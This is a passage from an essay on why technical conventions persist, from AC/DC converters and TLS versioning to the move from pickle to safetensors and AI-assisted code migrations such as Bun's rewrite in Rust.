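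Electric companies used rotary converters, machines that turned AC into DC near where it was used. A company could then build one large AC station outside a city and turn its small DC stations into substations, without changing the wires and motors they supplied. In a 1988 study, the economist Paul David, who wrote about QWERTY, and Julie Ann Bunn called such devices gateway technologies. They argued that the converter settled the contest between AC and DC by letting both kinds of equipment work in a single network. AC took over generation and long-distance transmission, where the network was growing, and the owners of DC equipment didn't have to scrap it.

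The drawback is that the old form can last for decades. According to ETHW's *AC vs. DC*, New York's DC supplier began changing over in 1928, and the last DC customer in Manhattan was still connected in 2007. Some customers in San Francisco used DC into the 2010s. Arup's *Five minute guide* notes that the converters were expensive and needed regular maintenance.

Repeated translation also wastes resources. *Edison's Final Revenge* (Schneider, 2008) describes data centres where power changed form five or six times between the grid and a computer's circuits. For every watt used to process data, these conversions took another 0.9 watts. Converting to DC once and distributing it around the building improved efficiency by 28 percent over typical equipment, but by only 5 percent over the best AC equipment.

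Egyedi and Spirco (2011), in *Standards in transitions*, distinguish a gateway built for two specific systems, such as the rotary converter, from a standardized one that anybody can connect to. Their main example is the shipping container, which lets a company move freight between sea, rail and road without repacking it. A port can buy new cranes, or a railway new wagons, without consulting the other, as long as the new equipment fits the container. A standardized gateway makes the systems it connects easier to change but is very hard to change itself. In 1990 only 1.6 percent of the world's containers did not have the standard heights and lengths.

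### Keeping a convention changeable

Designers can prepare for change by including a version number or leaving room for values that nobody has defined yet. Programs are usually supposed to ignore values they don't recognize, but a programmer can break that rule without noticing, because no such values exist when the program is written. The faulty program then works for years. When somebody defines a new value, the program fails, and by then it may be running on millions of machines.

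*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170, 2021), by Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly for the Internet Architecture Board, collects examples of protocols that became hard to change. The Internet Protocol has had a version number from the start, but IPv6 still needed a separate label on Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks, partly because some equipment processed every packet with the old label as IPv4. Thomson and Pauly conclude that a protocol can still be changed only if people keep using the mechanisms it provides for change.

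TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, had the same trouble. A browser announces the newest version it supports, and an older server should answer with the newest version it supports, but some servers broke the connection instead. In TLS 1.3, published in 2018, the browser therefore announces version 1.2 in the original field and lists the versions it supports in a newer one.

Google's David Benjamin devised GREASE to protect the newer fields, and it became RFC 8701 in January 2020. It reserves 16 values in several TLS fields that will never be assigned a meaning. For example, a browser adds one of these values, chosen at random, to the list of encryption methods it supports. A correct server ignores the value, but a faulty one fails as soon as its maker tests it with Chrome, while the fault is still easy to fix.

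GREASE checks that a server ignores values it doesn't recognize, but a server that passes may still fail if the order or structure of the messages changes. A careless programmer could also write a server that ignores only the 16 reserved values. But GREASE adds almost no overhead, and designers of newer protocols could copy it. For instance, MCP requests now include a version number, and clients could occasionally send an unknown optional field to check that servers ignore it.

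### When negotiation helps an attacker

If two programs can fall back to an older version of a protocol, an attacker may be able to force them to do so. When a server rejected a new version of TLS, browsers used to retry with older ones, going back as far as SSL 3.0, which dates from 1996. In October 2014 Google researchers described an attack called POODLE, in which someone who controlled part of the network made the newer attempts fail. The browser and server then used SSL 3.0 even though both supported a newer version. A flaw in SSL 3.0 let the attacker recover a login cookie, using an average of 256 requests per byte.

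The retries, not the version numbers, gave the attacker an opening. Browser makers had added retries to cope with servers that handled version numbers badly. Browsers soon dropped SSL 3.0, and a 2015 addition to TLS lets a browser mark a connection as a retry so that a server that supports a newer version can refuse it. These repairs suggest that in any convention with versions, both sides should be able to confirm that nobody has tampered with the choice of version, and old versions should have an end date. Otherwise an attacker can force a connection back to an old version and avoid the new one's protections.

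### From pickle to safetensors

AI developers have already replaced one risky convention of their own, at least for most new work. Developers who used PyTorch, a popular library for building models, long saved their models' weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading a stranger's file can run the stranger's code. Python's documentation warns people to load only files they trust.

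The risk was small while researchers mostly loaded their own files, but it grew when people began downloading models from public sites. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites.

Hugging Face had released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. Like a length-first string, the file specifies where everything ends, and it contains no instructions to run.

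Safetensors also loaded models faster, which gave developers a reason of their own to switch. In Hugging Face's own test, the small model GPT-2 loaded into a computer's main memory about 77 times faster from safetensors than from PyTorch's usual format, and onto a graphics processor about twice as fast. For BLOOM, a much larger model spread over eight graphics processors, loading time fell from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

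The AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors format. In results published in May 2023, the auditors reported no flaw that would let a file run code. They did find missing checks that allowed a file to be valid in two formats at once, so two programs could read it differently. The developers fixed the problem. In November 2023 Hugging Face made safetensors the default for saving models in Transformers, its main software library.

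Converting old files was riskier because a converter has to load a pickle file before rewriting it. Hugging Face ran a service that converted a model's file and proposed the new version to the model's owner. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over the service and propose altered files in its name.

*PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Since January 2025, PyTorch has by default loaded pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions. *PickleBall* found that such restrictions blocked 15 percent of the popular pickle models, so some users have a reason to turn the restricted mode off. In earlier versions, this mode also had a flaw that could let a file run code anyway.

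### What the successes had in common

In each case, only a few parties had to act to start the change. The ARPANET had a few hundred machines, Bell owned its exchanges, and a handful of companies could change most people's browsers. Hugging Face controlled both a popular library and the main site for sharing models.

It also helped when early adopters noticed a benefit themselves. Bell's calls connected faster and safetensors files loaded faster regardless of what anyone else did, so neither change depended on people caring about security.

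These advantages made new conventions normal but did not eliminate the old ones. NCP ended because the network's operators dropped its packets, and HTTP became rare after browsers began to penalize it. Nobody with similar power refused direct current or pickle files, and both remained in use long after a better option was available.

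## Whether AI makes conventions harder or easier to change

Replacing a convention has usually taken a lot of programming, as the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP did. AI models can now do much of this kind of work in days. But they were trained on existing code, so they may be more likely to use conventions that are already popular.

### Which libraries and languages models choose

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. All eight used the same three libraries most often. One of them, NumPy, which does calculations on large arrays of numbers, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it. When asked to start a new database project,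 every model used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99 of 100 answers.

Twist and colleagues also point out that each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, although Python has thousands of popular ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reference solutions used only 34.

To test the choice of programming language, the researchers described five projects for which Python is usually a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly, and let the models pick. Python was still the most used language in 58 percent of cases, and no model used Rust. The models' own ranked recommendations poorly predicted which languages they then used, so ignorance of the alternatives probably doesn't fully explain the preference for Python.

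Models may also work better with popular tools. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), AI agents built applications without human correction, and success was strongly skewed towards a few dominant frameworks (large libraries that shape a whole application). *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) compared pairs of similar libraries on six models and found significant differences in code quality in 11.17 percent of pairs. In the other pairs, a programmer would have had little reason to switch libraries to get better code from a model.

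Agents' library choices look less narrow on real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents used a broad set of libraries in the code changes they proposed, in line with the norms of each programming language. Following those norms is sensible, but it also keeps them in place. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a larger planned experiment to test whether agents concentrate on one library when they are told to reuse existing code but not which code to reuse.

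### How a preference could reinforce itself

If programmers accept a model's choices and publish the code, the next model will learn from it. This resembles the increasing returns in Arthur's economic model.

AI's effect on a convention depends on whether models amplify the preferences in their training data. Suppose library A appears in 60 percent of public code and library B in 40 percent. A model that used them in those proportions would leave the balance unchanged. But if it used A 90 percent of the time and wrote half of all new code, while people still used A 60 percent of the time, A's share of new code would be 75 percent. The next model would then be trained on code with a larger majority for A.

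Twist and colleagues found a possible cause of such exaggeration in temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely options. The open-weight models in the study had lower default temperatures and used a narrower range of libraries. But eight models are too few to separate the effect of temperature from that of other differences between them.

The full loop is still a hypothesis. Twist and colleagues mention it as a possible consequence, but they measured what models choose, not what later models learn from those choices. A developer can interrupt the loop by selecting different training data, and a user can interrupt it by naming a library in the request, whereas nobody in Arthur's model has that kind of control.

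The coding experiments don't show whether chat formats spread in the same way. Public web pages contain examples of ChatML markers and many chatbot answers, so a new model could pick up both before its developer teaches it any format. *When Context Gets Root* describes a different route, through logged conversations that developers deliberately use for training. Zhan and colleagues' tests of role markers are weak evidence against the web as a source, because special tokens gained most of their extra influence during instruction tuning. But web text might teach a model the ordinary spelling of a marker without affecting the special token. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical base models on web text from before and after 2023, then compare how readily they produce chat markers and assistant-style answers.

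### Rewriting a program in days

The evidence that AI weakens lock-in is more direct. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed three developers through 39 migrations over twelve months. The model generated 74 percent of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that it halved the total time. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) also used halving as its threshold for success, and counted the time spent finding the code, reviewing it and rolling it out. People still reviewed every change and added missing tests.

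By 2026 much larger jobs were taking less time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the software behind GitHub's coding assistant to Rust, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds the timetable. Anthropic (2026) reports on ten migrations that its developers completed in a month, including one of an internal tool.

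| Project | Languages | Size of new version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Zig to Rust | About 780,000 lines | 11 days |
| GitHub Copilot runtime | TypeScript to Rust | About 800,000 lines | About 14.5 weeks |
| Anthropic internal tool | Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines | A weekend |

Bun's migration cost about $165,000 in computation, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, and says the team would never have done it by hand. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once, some translating files and others looking for mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then monitored the work for most of the 11 days and corrected the instructions when something went wrong.

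Bun was well suited to this because it already had tests with over a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both the old and new versions. The new version passed all of them and fixed 128 bugs, but it also introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, a check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. The Rust compiler leaves the equivalent check out of release builds, so those builds never added the file.

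About 4 percent of the new code was in "unsafe" sections. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* argues that checking these roughly 13,000 sections may take far longer than the translation did. Somebody does have to check them, but the number somewhat exaggerates the problem, since 78 percent of the sections are a single line and Bun needs some of them to call C and C++ libraries.

Microsoft has advertised a goal of having one engineer rewrite a million lines of code in a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise millions of lines within months. Bun has since shown that this pace is possible for a well-tested program. Van Deursen's doubts are still reasonable for the many older programs that have far fewer tests.

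### Translating C

C is a harder case because much important software is written in it, and much of that software is old. On *CRUST-Bench*, a 2025 set of C-to-Rust tasks, the best model solved 15 percent at the first attempt and 37 percent with feedback on its errors. In June 2025 DARPA, as ARPA is now called, started a programme, TRACTOR, to automate such translation. *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer.

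The motive is the cost of rewriting code by hand. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026), who manages TRACTOR, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 per line. Bun's 31 cents per line isn't directly comparable, because it leaves out salaries and the original wasn't in C, but even a hundred times that would be only $31 per line.

In early 2026 Wallach thought it too soon to say which of TRACTOR's six teams was doing best. The programme's evaluation report combines the teams' results, according to *ORBIT* (2026), so it doesn't give a success rate for each approach. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) still describes human judgement as essential.

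The main difficulty is showing that the new program does the same thing as the old one. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) ran the published translations from eleven systems alongside the original programs and found faulty translations from all eleven, with 160 defects in total. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. In one translation, a command that should print the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

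Some of these systems are one or two years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Weak checking is a more general problem. Of 34 systems that Hassnain surveyed, only one was reported to have had its check tested on translations known to be wrong. Anthropic recommends running this test before a migration begins.

Careful checking can make individual replacements practical. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google's security team replaced the C code in giflib, an image library, without slowing it down. Differential fuzzing runs both versions on many generated inputs and compares the results. The project still needed ongoing human oversight.

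### What cheap rewriting leaves in place

Cheaper rewriting doesn't necessarily end lock-in. In the invented example of two connecting railways, a broader gauge was worth 5 to each, but a railway that converted alone lost traffic worth 6. If AI cut the cost of conversion from 3 to 0.5, that railway would still end up 1.5 worse off. Even free conversion would leave it 1 worse off, because it would lose more by no longer matching its neighbour than it gained from the broader gauge.

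Lower costs matter more where conversion used to cost more than it was worth. If the cost fell from 7 to 0.5, the two railways would gain from changing together instead of losing, but they would still have to agree to do it. Sumner could choose a language without such an agreement because Bun's users could keep running the same JavaScript.

Under TRACTOR's rules, a translated program can change its internal structure as long as it behaves the same from outside, but a translated library has to keep the original's function names and the form of their inputs, so that existing C programs can use it without changes. If the old library expected a string ending in a zero byte, the new one must too. Rewriting every C library this way could remove many memory errors without changing the C string convention.

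AI can also help other parties adapt. Crosley's *Anthropic Python SDK 1.0 Migration* explains that when Anthropic released version 1.0 of the Python library for its models, programmers could have Claude Code make the necessary edits, then review the changes themselves. An agent could propose a similar change to thousands of open-source projects, but each owner would have to accept it. Companies therefore keep supporting programs that haven't been updated. After changing two of its interfaces in August 2026, Anthropic continued to return the old format to any program that requested it.

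Conventions are hard to change in equipment that nobody maintains. A coding model can write IPv6 support for an old router, but somebody has to install it, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates. Similarly, a developer can publish a new open-weight model with a better chat template, but people who downloaded the old model still have weights trained on the old markers. Rewriting the surrounding software doesn't undo that training.

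### The case that formats hardly matter

One could object that none of this matters much for AI, because wire formats, the layouts in which programs exchange data, are easy to convert. A program needs only a parser to read one format and a few rules for writing the other. Bifrost is a service that connects applications to different models. Its manual, *Anthropic*, lists the steps for converting OpenAI-style requests to Anthropic's format, which include moving the system message to its own field, grouping tool results and renaming settings. A capable model can quickly write and test such a converter.

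Converters also let one party change without the others' agreement, which easier rewriting can't do. In the railway example, suppose a device for moving wagons between gauges cut the traffic loss from 6 to 1. If changing gauge cost 0.5, a railway that changed alone would gain 3.5. Good converters can let a company adopt a new message format without waiting for its customers. They also weaken the case for common standards such as MCP, because separate connectors are much less of a burden if a model can write and maintain them.

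This argument is convincing for differences in layout, such as two ways of writing a parcel number, where lock-in is not a concern.

But parsers are easier to write than to get exactly right. Wallach's rough judgement is that hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80 percent of publicly listed vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. A memory-safe language would prevent many of those flaws, but a parser written in one can still read a message differently from the program that sent it. In translations of TRACTOR's test programs by a system called ACTOR, about half the defects that Hassnain found came from reading numbers differently. Many C programs accept " 12", with a space in front, but Rust's usual function for parsing numbers rejects it.

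A converter also can't supply information that the original format left out. It can move a system message to another field, but it can't recover reasoning that a provider has hidden or verify who sent an unsigned email. It can't fit a 128-bit address into 32 bits unless it keeps a record elsewhere, as address translators do. In these cases, one side has to start sending something new and the other has to start using it.
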